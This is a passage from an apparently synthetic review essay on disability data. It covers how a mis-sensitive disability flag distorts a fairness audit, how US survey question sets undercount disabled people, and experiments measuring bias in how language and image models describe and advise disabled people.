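The auditor, who has only the flag, makes a different calculation:

1. The rate for flagged applicants is 138 ÷ 920 = 15%.
2. The other 9,080 applicants received 464 + 800 = 1,264 wrongful denials, and 1,264 ÷ 9,080 = 13.9%.
3. The gap appears to be 15 − 13.9 = 1.1 percentage points.

The audit understates the gap between disabled applicants and the comparison group by 19 points. About 15 of those points are missing because the agency treated flagged applicants much better than disabled applicants as a whole. The other four are missing because the 1,080 missed people are counted in the comparison group and raise its rate.

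Low sensitivity alone would have distorted the audit far less. If the flag had missed people at random, so that the agency wrongly refused 30.1% of both the flagged and the missed, the auditor would have seen a gap of 17.7 points. The audit fails mainly because the people the flag misses are the ones the agency refuses most often. This could happen if caseworkers who see the flag ask for more evidence before refusing a claim.

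The audit can also overstate the gap. If the agency had wrongly refused 43% of the flagged applicants and 15% of the missed ones, the true gap would be 18 points and the audit would report 32. *Incidence and Outcomes of Surgically Managed Ectopic Pregnancy in Women With Disabilities*, a study based on administrative health data, suggests how either error could arise. Staff may record a disability more often when a patient fares badly and the disability seems to be a cause, or may leave it out when more urgent diagnoses fill the available fields. The net effect is hard to estimate, according to the study. Asking people directly does not fully solve the problem. *Impairment and Disability Identity and Perceptions of Trust, Respect, and Fairness*, a survey of US adults, found that some people with impairments did not consider themselves disabled, while some people without impairments did.

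Audits of racial discrimination have a similar problem when they must infer race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) tested two methods on mortgage data, using location as the only clue to race. One method assigned people to a race when the estimated probability passed a threshold, and its results changed greatly with the threshold. The other split each person across races according to the probabilities, and it underestimated the overall gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that using inferred race as a category in a regression produces estimates that mix the effects of several groups. The 13.9% in the invented audit is a simple mixture of this kind, made from rates of 43% and 10%.

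Knowing the flag's sensitivity would not be enough to correct the audit. The auditor could calculate that the flag had missed 1,080 disabled people, but not how many of the 1,264 denials were theirs. The denial rate for disabled applicants could be anywhere from about 9 points lower than the rate for other applicants, if none of the 1,080 were denied, to about 59 points higher, if all of them were.

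Missing labels may matter less when an auditor is choosing a method to make a model fairer. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid race and sex labels from such methods. Hiding them changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, while repeating the whole audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%, partly because each repeat could draw different data. But Tomar still used the complete labels to measure the gaps and choose the method, which the auditor in the invented district could not do.

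### What more data would cure

Chen and colleagues divide a model's error for a group into three parts. Variance is error that comes from the particular sample used in training, and more cases can reduce it. Bias, in this technical sense, is error from a type of model that cannot fit the group's pattern, and a more flexible model may reduce it. Only new facts can reduce noise. They describe the effect of more cases with a curve:

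error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here *n* is the number of training cases, α sets the size of the reducible error, β sets how fast that error falls as *n* grows, and δ is the error that remains however many cases are added. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, the total error is 20% with 100 cases, 11% with 10,000 and 10.1% with a million. Beyond a certain point, the agency would do better to spend its money on recording another fact about each person than on adding more cases.

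The analysis by Chen and colleagues leaves out historical bias in the target, so it does not cover Lena's problem. More cases would bring the model closer to the floor for predicting hours delivered, which is the wrong quantity. The four mechanisms respond to extra data as follows:

| Mechanism | Effect of many more records of the same kind | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | The model can learn the need if enough people share the same pattern | More cases of each rare pattern |
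| Poor proxy | Lena's prediction stays at 24 hours | Assessments of need that ignore staffing |
| Coarse categories | Everyone in the band still gets 30 hours | Facts that distinguish people within the band |
| Hidden group membership | The apparent gap stays at about 1 point | Better disability questions, at least for a sample |

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of leaving people out of training data with the effects of mislabelling them. They altered the training data in seven datasets, then tested the models on unaltered data. In a set of chest X-rays, the gap in sensitivity between men and women began at 1 percentage point. Removing every woman from the training data widened it to 6 points. Keeping the women but labelling a fifth of those with disease as healthy widened it to 9, and labelling all the women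 with disease as healthy widened it to 48. In most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group made little difference. In six of eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when the group was left out than when it was included with a fifth of its positive labels wrong, although some of the differences were tiny.

Ceccon and colleagues studied groups defined by gender, race, age, marital status and skin type. A model can do well for a group missing from its training data if the patterns in everyone else's data also apply to that group. This is less likely for people who use ventilators at night, so the experiments don't show that having few such cases in a dataset is harmless. They support checking the prediction target before recruiting more people into a dataset, because thousands of extra records from districts like Lena's would only make the model's estimate of 24 hours more precise.

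More data can also make a misleading audit more convincing. With 10,000 applicants, the apparent gap of 1.1 points has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the auditor would probably report no clear difference. With a million applicants and the same flag, the margin falls to about 0.2 points, and the auditor can be confident of the wrong answer. Careful interviews with 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged applicants would be much more useful. About 119 would be disabled, and the agency would have wrongly refused about 51 of them. That would put the wrongful refusal rate among disabled people the flag missed at about 43%, give or take 9 points, and reveal most of the hidden gap.

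Even this assumes that the interviewer can recognize a wrongful denial. According to *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), errors in the labels used for an audit make its results unreliable. If the agency is wrong about who qualifies, better disability questions will not correct the error.

### Whether human assessors make the same errors

Human assessors can make these errors too. They seldom meet people with rare conditions, they may judge need by what similar clients receive, and they have to apply the same bands. The arithmetic of the hidden gap would be the same if people had made all 10,000 decisions. Models can also learn errors from human decisions. Trewin notes that if an insurer routinely denies coverage to disabled people, a model trained on its decisions will do the same.

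In the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors helped decide which patients to enrol, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random within each narrow range of risk scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each range would have made it 26.9%. The doctors corrected only a small part of the software's bias, which is a reason to doubt that human review will catch such errors. The comparison does not show how doctors would have chosen without the software, since it had already determined which patients they were prompted to consider. Administrative rules also affected enrolment.

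A human assessor, however, can find out something that is not on file. An assessor who visited Ruth at home would have to climb the eleven steps. Different assessors also make different mistakes. Suppose each assessor has a 40% chance of wrongly refusing a particular applicant, independently of the others. If the applicant applies twice and gets a different assessor each time, the chance of two refusals is 16%. Software that always gives the same answer to the same file will refuse the second application if it refused the first. In practice, assessors who share training, quotas or prejudices are not fully independent, so the advantage is smaller.

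Because software is consistent, its errors are also easier to study and correct. Obermeyer and colleagues could examine one algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients, and changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the measured bias. Changing how thousands of doctors judge need would be much harder. The objection is therefore strong when the alternative to software is an assessor with the same incomplete file, the same bands and no time for a visit, but weaker when the assessor can ask questions and depart from the formula.

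## Measurement studies: whom surveys and health records miss

The survey question in the invented audit identified 46% of disabled applicants. Some real survey questions also identify 46% or fewer of the disabled people in certain groups, but more than 90% in others. Most health records don't include a question about disability.

### Two sets of six questions

Most US federal surveys identify disabled people with six yes-or-no questions from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau runs every year. The set, known as the ACS-6, dates in its current form from 2008, and in 2011 the US health department made it the minimum standard for federal surveys. The main alternative is the Washington Group Short Set, named after a group of national statistical offices that the UN set up in 2001 to make disability statistics comparable between countries. Hall, Kurth and colleagues (2022),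 in *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability*, reproduce both sets. In condensed form, the questions ask about:

| Activity | ACS-6 | Washington Group Short Set |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Blindness, or serious difficulty even with glasses | Difficulty even with glasses |
| Hearing | Deafness, or serious difficulty | Difficulty even with a hearing aid |
| Thinking | Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions | Difficulty remembering or concentrating |
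| Walking | Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | Difficulty walking or climbing stairs |
| Self-care | Difficulty bathing or dressing | Difficulty washing all over or dressing |
| Errands | Difficulty shopping or visiting a doctor alone | Not asked |
| Communicating | Not asked | Difficulty understanding or being understood |

Surveys using the ACS-6 count someone as disabled if they answer "yes" to at least one question. The Washington Group set offers four answers: "no difficulty", "some difficulty", "a lot of difficulty", and "cannot do at all". Its developers recommend counting people as disabled if they choose either of the last two answers for at least one question.

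Ruth, who cannot climb stairs, would count as disabled under both sets. But suppose a man with severe depression has some difficulty concentrating on most days and no other difficulty on the list. He would count as non-disabled under the Washington Group set. On the ACS-6, he would have to decide whether his difficulty was "serious", and he might well say yes.

Hall and colleagues describe the 2008 version of the ACS-6 as reflecting the social model, because its questions are about functioning instead of diagnoses. But neither set includes questions about barriers such as the eleven steps to Ruth's front door.

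### How many disabled people the questions identify

Landes, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative performance of disability measures*, tested both sets on data from the National Health Interview Survey, a US government survey of households, for 2010 to 2018. The survey separately asked adults whether they had trouble with everyday activities and, if so, which of 35 conditions caused it. The researchers selected people who named one of eight causes that the website of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination, clearly identifies as disabilities. They then calculated the share of these people whom each set counted as disabled, which is the set's sensitivity for that group:

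| Cause of the activity limitation | ACS-6 | Washington Group Short Set |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing disability | 94.4% | 67.5% |
| Vision disability | 91.4% | 65.5% |
| Intellectual disability | 88.9% | 50.9% |
| Other developmental disability | 83.0% | 51.9% |
| Birth defect | 82.5% | 50.8% |
| Diabetes | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Depression, anxiety or emotional problem | 80.3% | 46.1% |
| Cancer | 74.3% | 46.7% |

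Out of 1,000 people with an activity-limiting mental health disability, the ACS-6 questions would miss 197 and the Washington Group questions would miss 539. Both sets are best at identifying hearing and vision disabilities, which their questions mention directly.

The two columns come mostly from different respondents. For mental health, 6,326 people answered the ACS-6 and 3,788 answered the Washington Group set. But in 2011 and 2012 the survey gave some people both sets, including 2,321 with a mental health disability. Their answers produced percentages similar to those in the columns, so the gaps of 26 to 38 points are unlikely to result from differences between the samples.

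The percentages probably overstate how well the two sets identify disabled people in general, since everyone in the study had already reported an activity limitation elsewhere in the survey. Respondents reported their own conditions, and Landes and colleagues did not weight the results to represent the US population. Because the study included only disabled people, it cannot show how often either set counts a non-disabled person as disabled.

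Hall and colleagues gave both question sets to the same 2,164 adults aged 18 to 64, all of whom had reported a physical or mental condition that affected their daily activities or required them to use special equipment. The ACS-6 missed 19.5% of them, and the Washington Group set missed 43.1%. Among people who gave mental illness as their main disability, the ACS-6 missed 22.7% and the Washington Group set missed 58.7%. Those missed included people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, multiple sclerosis and congestive heart failure.

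Hall and colleagues recruited participants through disability organizations and an online marketplace for paid tasks, not by random sampling. The participants were more educated and more often female than disabled adults in general, and the survey probably left out many people with severe intellectual disabilities or unreliable internet access. The exact percentages may not hold nationally, but the comparison between the two sets is fairly reliable.

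A survey can also count someone without recording their main disability. Of the 589 people in the sample whose main disability was physical, 130 did not report serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs. About 71 of those 130 answered "no" to all six questions, and the rest would be counted only under another category, such as hearing.

Hall and colleagues suggest that the word "difficulty" causes some of these omissions. Someone who avoids stairs, or who has enough help with dressing, may truthfully report no difficulty. The person with chronic pain described by Newman-Griffis and colleagues might also report none, and could then go uncounted in the statistics.

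### The cost of a wider definition

A lower cut-off would identify more people. When Hall and colleagues also counted those who answered "some difficulty", the Washington Group set missed only 4.4% of their sample. But the Census Bureau's testing suggested this cut-off would classify 31.7% of the US population as disabled, Fortune (2023) reported. The figure was 13.9% with the bureau's existing questions and 8.1% with the recommended Washington Group cut-off, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

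Part of the improvement may come from counting people for minor problems unrelated to their main disability. In the sample that Hall and colleagues studied, 53.9% of people had at least some difficulty seeing, but only 8.5% had a lot of difficulty or could not see at all. A count that includes people with only some difficulty could work for an agency trying to find everyone who might face discrimination, but not for one deciding how many home-care workers to hire.

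The ACS-6 probably also counts some people as disabled by mistake. Hall and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than half of the people who answered "yes" to at least one of its questions gave inconsistent answers over time. Some had temporary difficulties, such as those after an injury.

*Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), by an economist at the US Social Security Administration, applies a much broader legal definition of disability. In 2008 Congress extended the ADA to impairments that substantially limit a major bodily function, such as normal cell growth. Among adults aged 18 to 64 who had ever had cancer, diabetes or epilepsy, the ACS-6 identified 34% as disabled. Landes and colleagues found far higher percentages for cancer and diabetes because they included only people whose condition currently limited their activities, while the economist also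 included people who had recovered.

Adding people with a history of these three conditions or of major depression would raise the disability rate among working-age adults from 11% to about 27%, an increase of 33 million people. The article does not argue that surveys should adopt this broader definition. It also cites a 2014 study in which 34% of people receiving federal disability benefits answered "no" to all six questions. A broad definition is less likely to explain that figure, because recipients had to meet the benefit programs' own eligibility rules.

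### The case for the Washington Group questions

International comparison is the main argument for the Washington Group set. *Harmonizing Disability Data To Improve Disability Research And Policy* (Mont, Madans and colleagues, 2022) reports that 111 countries used it in a census or survey between 2009 and 2021. When two surveys use different questions and find different rates of disability, nobody can tell whether the populations differ or only the wording does. The same problem arises when agencies within one country use different questions.

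The set is short enough for a census, and its graded answers let researchers choose a cut-off that suits their purpose. Mont and colleagues also argue that questions about functioning avoid some of the stigma attached to the word "disability". For surveys with more space, the Washington Group has longer versions that cover anxiety, depression, pain, fatigue, and use of the arms and hands.

Much of the disagreement is about what a survey is for. Mont and colleagues want to compare disabled and non-disabled people's schooling, work and health, which a survey can do without finding every disabled person. Landes and colleagues want statistics that include everyone whom disability policy should reach. The Washington Group's developers have acknowledged that the short set misses some disabled people.

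Even a comparison can be wrong if the set misses some groups of people more than others. Hall and colleagues point out that people with mental illness are often shut out of work and education. When a survey counts many of them as non-disabled, the employment gap between disabled and non-disabled people looks smaller than it is, as the hidden gap did in the invented audit.

Surveys that ask identically worded questions can still produce different disability rates. The ACS-6 questions classified 11.1% of working-age adults as disabled in the 2023 ACS but 16.2% in a 2020 federal survey of drug use and mental health. Differences in the surveys' subject matter and setting may explain part of that gap.

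### The dispute over the American Community Survey

In October 2023 the Census Bureau proposed replacing the ACS-6 with questions based on the Washington Group set, starting with the 2025 survey. It wanted to match international standards and collect more detail about how much difficulty people have. However, it planned to use the recommended cut-off for its main estimates. Based on the Bureau's own test results, this would have reduced the estimated number of disabled people by about 40%.

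The Census Bureau received more than 12,000 comments on its proposed changes to the American Community Survey, and most raised concerns about the disability questions. The bureau's *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* (2024) lists the main objections, including fears that programmes would lose funding and that people who reported "some difficulty" would be left out of the figures. Changing the questions would also have interrupted the data series, leaving a gap until 2030 in the five-year data that researchers use for small areas.

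Marlene Sallo, who directs the National Disability Rights Network and sat on a Census Bureau advisory committee, has a degenerative spine condition that causes difficulty only on some days. She worried that the new questions might not count people whose difficulty comes and goes.

The bureau halted the change in February 2024. That November its director, Robert Santos, promised not to change the disability questions in 2025 or 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions* (2024). Many critics of the change had little enthusiasm for the existing questions either. Landes told The Nation's Health that the ACS questions were "flawed themselves".

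The ACS still used yes-or-no questions when the National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count* (2026) came out in July. The Census Bureau has continued to publish disability figures from the survey. Its *Differences in Old-Age Disability Rates by Education Level* (2026) reported in November that rates among older adults fell in 2025. The bureau (2026) plans to release the next five-year estimates, covering 2021 to 2025, in January 2027.

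A similar argument has now begun over the National Health Interview Survey, which already uses the six-question Washington Group set. CDC's *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2026) proposes a shorter survey for 2028 that keeps the set as its core measure of disability. NCHS's *Redesigned National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) 2028 Adult Questionnaire Draft* (2026) adds graded questions about running errands and taking part in social activities, which would identify some people whom the six questions miss.

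Officials expect to cut the adult survey from 490 health questions to between 200 and 225, according to ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026). Proposed cuts include questions about wheelchairs, canes and hearing aids. Some researchers and advocates estimate that the shorter survey could misclassify up to a quarter of wheelchair users, and more than a third of blind or deaf people, as non-disabled. The estimate for blind or deaf people is close to what Landes and colleagues found for the Washington Group set alone. The official in charge of the survey attributed the redesign to tight budgets and a shortage of interviewers, and had not settled the final list of cuts by October.

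### Why health records rarely identify disabled people

An electronic health record is the digital file that a health provider keeps on a patient, with coded fields and free-text notes. Rotenberg, Mesinovic and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine learning to improve analysis of electronic health data on disability* that these records have no standard question about disability, although they record characteristics such as ethnicity and gender. Existing sets of questions tend to be too long for a clinic or to leave out some kinds of disability. Staff who ask about disability when taking a medical history rarely update the answer.

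Researchers therefore use substitutes, most commonly a list of diagnosis codes that they associate with disability. Such lists often cover only one type of impairment, such as sight loss, and researchers have only partly checked them against other evidence. Diagnosis codes also do not show how a condition affects daily life, such as whether a patient with cerebral palsy walks to work or needs help to eat.

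Registers of disabled people can be more precise, but they cover only certain groups. In the UK, people with learning disabilities can join a register that entitles them to services such as an annual health check. Joining this register is voluntary. Registers of people with impaired sight depend on a clinician's certificate. Rotenberg and colleagues expect both kinds of register to miss many of the people they are meant to cover.

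British health and care staff can also add a flag to a record to show that a patient needs an adjustment, such as a longer appointment or an examination table that can be lowered. This flag would be more useful to Ruth's doctor than another copy of her diagnosis. But many staff do not know about the flags or do not use them, and practice varies between providers, so a missing flag is poor evidence that a patient needs no adjustment.

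Researchers can also link health records to a source that does identify disabled people. Researchers in England did this with census answers to study deaths from COVID-19, after the authorities lifted some restrictions on linking data. South Korea routinely links its national disability register to cancer and insurance records. Linking can be legally and technically difficult, and it carries over the gaps in the other source. A register of benefit claimants, for instance, leaves out anyone who could not get through the assessment.

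Rotenberg and colleagues cite a new US standard for disability data in health records, due to take effect in 2026, as a sign of progress. The standard would give hospitals a consistent place to record disability, but staff would still have to ask patients about it, and ask again as their lives changed. The paper, a commentary, does not estimate how many disabled patients current records fail to identify. It proposes using AI to infer disability from existing records, which could introduce new errors.

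Even a record that identifies a patient as disabled may be incomplete. Clinicians sometimes attribute a new symptom to a disability they already know about, a mistake known as diagnostic overshadowing. Emeto (2026), in *Navigating a new era in cardiovascular disease epidemiology*, describes how this can delay the diagnosis of heart disease and keep it out of administrative data. If a doctor attributed a patient's breathlessness to her spinal injury, software that read her file would find no record of a heart problem.

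### How people drop out of the data

The National Health Interview Survey covers only civilians who live outside institutions. If Ruth had to enter a nursing home because she could not get enough help at home, the survey would no longer cover her. Emeto reports that many clinical trials of heart treatments also exclude disabled people by setting requirements for cognition or communication, often without a clear scientific or ethical reason.

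Other people receive a form they cannot complete. Saito and Imahashi (2025), in *Impact of Missing Values in the Self-Administered Washington Group Short Set*, examined a 2022 survey of disabled people in Japan. Survey staff visited households to find eligible people and left a questionnaire with each of the 24,427 they identified. Family members could answer for someone who was unable to, and local authorities could supply Braille forms or interpreters, though the help varied. About 60% of recipients returned the form.

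Saito and Imahashi analysed the answers of 12,822 adults. The Washington Group set classified 5,665 of them (44%) as disabled and 4,985 (39%) as non-disabled. It could not classify the other 2,172 (17%) because they had left at least one question blank and their remaining answers fell below the cut-off. For example, someone who reported no difficulty with five activities but skipped the question about communication could belong in either group.

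The share of people counted as disabled depends heavily on how a statistician treats those blanks. If the statistician drops the 2,172 people with blanks, the set appears to classify 53% of the sample as disabled. Treating every blank as "no difficulty" lowers this to 44%, and assuming that everyone with a blank is disabled raises it to 61%. Software that scores a blank as zero need makes the same assumption as the 44% estimate, whether or not anyone intended it.

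After adjustment for age, sex and whether someone else had answered for the person, the odds of an unclear result were 2.9 times as high for people with an official certificate of intellectual disability as for people without one. Dropping incomplete forms would therefore remove a disproportionate number of people with intellectual disabilities.

No comparison group answered the same questions in an interview, so the study cannot show how many blanks an interviewer would have prevented. Its results are still a warning for the redesigned US health survey, which would start with online and paper forms and send interviewers to only some of the households that did not respond.

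People may also keep a disability private, for example to avoid the hiring discrimination that Trewin describes. Mont and colleagues note that people may be less willing to answer when they do not know how an organization will use the information. In the National Disability Rights Network's report, disability advocates and researchers named distrust of government, fear of discrimination, and inaccessible forms as obstacles to taking part in federal surveys. Their experience makes it plausible that distrust and fear lead people to withhold answers, but the report does not measure how many do.

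Emeto warns that insurers, employers and immigration authorities could misuse disability records, and recommends legal limits on their use. Without such limits, fear of misuse could lead some people to give less information when asked a more detailed question.

### Disabled people in AI training data

Developers often train medical AI on health records, trial data and large research collections, so gaps in these sources can pass into the models. Emeto argues that the patient data used to train clinical AI typically does not adequately represent disabled people. The UK Biobank holds data on more than 500,000 people and the US *All of Us* programme on more than 800,000, but large collections like these rarely record disability in a structured field.

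The evidence for Emeto's claim is mostly indirect. The article is a narrative review of 39 selected sources. Its examples of biased medical AI include the study of race by Obermeyer and colleagues. According to Emeto, developers of AI for heart disease rarely report how well it works for disabled people, and no audits examine this.

Such an audit would have to distinguish between people who are missing from a dataset and people who are in it but not identified as disabled. A trial that excluded people with intellectual disabilities provides no data on how they respond to a treatment. A hospital's records, by contrast, may include thousands of disabled patients, and a model can learn from their cases even if nobody has labelled them as disabled. But without those labels, the developer cannot count these patients or check the model's results for them separately.

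Some information is missing because of how devices collect data. Emeto notes that manufacturers test wearable health monitors mainly on younger people who can walk. A step counter would record little of Ruth's activity, however far she travelled in her wheelchair, so a model trained on step counts might classify her as inactive.

None of these studies traces a gap in the data to a wrong decision about a particular person. Hall and colleagues argue that services for people with mental illness may receive too little money because surveys undercount them, but they did not measure any shortfall. Going by Landes and colleagues' figures, an agency that used the Washington Group set to screen applicants for home care could turn away about half of those with activity-limiting intellectual disabilities. But the set was designed for statistics, and Mont and colleagues say that adopting it need not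 change anyone's eligibility for support. Proving harm would require comparing the decisions that a system makes or informs with what people needed.

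## Controlled experiments: how AI models describe and judge disabled people

A researcher can test how mentioning a disability changes a language model's output by giving the model two prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as the words "who uses a wheelchair". An agency's records don't allow this comparison, because they cannot show what would have happened to Ruth if she had not been disabled, or if someone had worded her file differently. Models can answer the same prompt in different ways, so the researcher repeats the comparison over many prompts or many runs. If the outputs still differ on average, the changed detail caused the difference.

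A model should sometimes answer disabled people differently, such as when a traveller who mentions a wheelchair asks how to reach the airport. Researchers therefore need a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and much of the uncertainty in these experiments comes from this scoring.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Hutchinson and colleagues in which software for detecting toxic language gave disproportionately negative scores to text that mentioned disability. In 2023, focus groups run by Gadiraju and colleagues identified subtle stereotypes in the output of large language models.

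### Questions with and without a disability

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft 234 everyday questions, then made nine versions of each by adding a type of disability. For example, "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" gained the words "as a person with speech impairments". The study tested every version on 21 models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored the answers in three ways. One program counted positive and negative words, and another estimated how favourably the text presented people. A separate language model marked each answer out of ten for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

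The judge scored many answers to disability questions at least 5% lower than the answers to the matching neutral questions. The share ranged from 23% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to 57% for the smallest Qwen model, and was 49% for GPT-4o. On the two measures of tone, the shares ranged from 47% to 62%.

These percentages show how often an answer got worse, but not by how much, and they leave out answers that got better. If tone varied at random, nearly half the answers might score lower than their neutral counterparts, so a figure of 55% is weak evidence by itself. The tests on average scores are better evidence. In all 21 models, the judge's average score was lower for answers to the disability questions, by more than chance would explain.

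Some of the mistakes could waste a user's time or money. Models recommended screen readers, which read text aloud, to people with hearing impairments, and suggested captions to people who could not see them. One answer described a non-existent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions.

Part of the gap may arise because the disability questions are harder. Advising a podcaster with a speech impairment, for example, takes more specific knowledge than advising most people who are starting a podcast. In a small follow-up, Panda and colleagues added a list of assistive technologies to the prompt. On technology questions about speech impairments, the judge's average mark rose from 6.79 to 7.18 for a Llama model and from 7.05 to 7.69 for a Mistral model. The list did not help everywhere, and the Llama model's marks on healthcare questions fell slightly. Still, the result suggests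 that some bad answers came from a lack of relevant facts rather than from bias against disabled people.

Kim and colleagues at Microsoft held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people, and drew on their experience of AI to develop a list of 12 kinds of harm and 175 prompts to test for them. Eighty-one prompts were ordinary requests, and 94 were meant to provoke a bad answer, for instance by asking why people with visual impairments should not vote. The researchers ran the prompts on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Two raters from a team of four, all with lived experience of disability, judged each of the 525 answers, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

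Under the final labels, 23.6% of the answers were harmful, with rates of 32.0% for Llama, 22.9% for Grok and 16.0% for Phi. About one in seven of the ordinary requests led to a harmful answer. One answer told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another gave a comprehensive list of outdoor dangers to a user who felt unsafe leaving the house and had asked what could go wrong outdoors.

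These rates do not apply to everyday use, because the team wrote the prompts to expose problems. The prompts also have no versions that leave out the disability, so the study can identify dangerous answers but cannot measure how often the same model gives equally bad advice to people who do not mention a disability.

### Pictures of disabled people

A request for an image of "a disabled person" doesn't specify an age, setting or type of disability, so the result shows what the model supplies by default.

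*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) ran 352 prompts through 17 image models, 20 times each, producing 119,680 pictures. Some prompts mentioned no disability, and some added a place, an activity or a personal characteristic. In every model, "disabled" and "mobility impaired" produced mostly wheelchair users, and the pictures for those two terms varied least. Pictures of blind people often included a blindfold.

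Prompts that mentioned disability also produced pictures of older people. Older white women appeared about 11 times as often when the prompt said "disabled" as when it mentioned no disability, and nearly 20 times as often when it said "mobility impaired." Disability becomes more common with age, so accurate pictures would also show somewhat older people. But young white women appeared only about a third as often when the prompt said "disabled," although many young women are disabled.

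Lichtenberg and colleagues also used software to score how "warm" and "competent" the people looked, by comparing each picture with words such as "confident" or "lazy". People in the "disabled" and "mobility impaired" pictures scored lowest on both. These scores are weaker evidence than the wheelchair count, because the software learned from existing pictures and text and may itself associate a wheelchair with incompetence. A low score could therefore reflect a bias in the picture, the software or both.

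A smaller study by Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, supports the finding about wheelchairs with a different method. They generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of two older models, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3, and measured how alike the pictures were on a scale where 1 means identical. In Stable Diffusion XL, pictures of "a person with a disability" had an average similarity of 0.90 to pictures of people with mobility impairments, compared with 0.81 for blind people and 0.82 for deaf people. DALL·E 3 showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

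These pictures do harm by misrepresenting disabled people, since nobody uses them to decide benefits. A person with epilepsy or chronic pain, for example, looks nothing like the standard image.

### Portraits that are too positive

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared social media posts that AI models wrote when asked to write as a disabled person with 1,250 Reddit posts by people who identified themselves as disabled. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral each wrote 360 posts, divided among six descriptions: a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression.

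Software that scored the posts' tone rated between 96% and almost 100% of each model's posts as positive, and 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. Another program found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47% of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when the prompt asked the model to write as someone with depression. Words such as "community", "grateful" and "proud" were more typical of the models' posts, while "job", "pain", "doctor" and "money" were more typical of the Reddit posts.

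The contrast probably exaggerates how far the models' writing departs from disabled people's ordinary lives. People often turn to a forum when something has gone wrong, and 204 of the Reddit posts came from a forum about depression, while the models were told to introduce themselves. The models were also almost as cheerful when asked to write as "a person", with no disability mentioned, so much of the cheerfulness has nothing to do with disability.

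The comparison between the two sets of generated posts avoids these problems, since the same models wrote both from similar prompts. Bombieri and colleagues found that posts in a disabled person's voice dwelt on inclusion, determination and struggle, while those by an unspecified person were more about careers, dinners, festivals and travel. Although the posts in a disabled person's voice were upbeat, all three models used more words associated with sadness in them, and two used more words associated with fear.

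Even flattering portraits can be stereotypes under Corvi and colleagues' definition. Bombieri and colleagues argue that relentlessly optimistic portraits marginalize people who are struggling and make hardship look like a test of character when the cause may be an inaccessible building or a lack of money. They also accept that some disabled people like being described as resilient, while others find it disrespectful.

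The argument is stronger when someone uses the text to make a decision. If Ruth asked a model to help draft her application and it wrote about her independence and positive outlook instead of the steps and the pans she can't reach, a caseworker might reasonably conclude that she was coping. That example is hypothetical, and Bombieri and colleagues did not test how readers respond to the posts.

### Automatic scoring and human judgement

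Software produced most of the scores in these studies because 119,680 pictures were too many to rate by hand. Its scores can differ sharply from those of human raters.

Kim and colleagues ran two standard safety filters, one from OpenAI and one trained to recognize hate speech, on the answers their raters had judged. The filters flagged 1% and 2% of the answers the raters had labelled harmful, and all of those flagged were stereotypes. Advice to touch a hot pan contains no insult, so a filter designed to detect insults won't flag it. A developer who relied on such filters could report an almost perfect safety record for a model that gives dangerous advice.

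Tian and colleagues found that software and people could disagree about which of two image models produced more negative pictures. For pictures of people with bipolar disorder, depression or anxiety, the software labelled the overall mood negative in 99% of the Stable Diffusion XL images and 88% of the DALL·E 3 images. Three human raters compared pairs of pictures, one from each model, and chose the DALL·E 3 picture as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. Tian and colleagues think the software relied on obvious cues such as facial expressions, while the people noticed dark rooms and isolated figures. However, the raters were not disabled, and only one showed a clear preference when the researchers analysed each rater's judgements separately.

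Disabled raters also disagree with one another. In DisaBench, two raters gave different verdicts on 143 of the 525 answers. Their average agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.18 for erasure and 0.09 for pity and glorification, the category closest to the cheerful posts. They agreed most about physical danger and stereotyping.

A different fifth rater might therefore have produced a noticeably different overall rate. The rate would have been 40% if every disputed answer had counted as harmful and about 13% if none had. The fifth rater was an expert in testing AI systems but had no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than the raters whose disability matched the category.

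Language models can do much better than safety filters when asked specifically about ableism (prejudice against disabled people). In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), 110 disabled people marked and explained ableist wording in short stories, and GPT-4o did the same. More than 100 other disabled people then compared the two sets of notes. They agreed equally with both but preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and easier to read. They valued the human notes for their emotional depth and cultural grounding.

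Pilot readers had already found ableism in the stories tested, so the result does not show how often GPT-4o would object to harmless text. Disabled readers also disagreed about some lines, so no scoring system could match all of their judgments. In one line, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews, and a third of participants called the sentence ableist.

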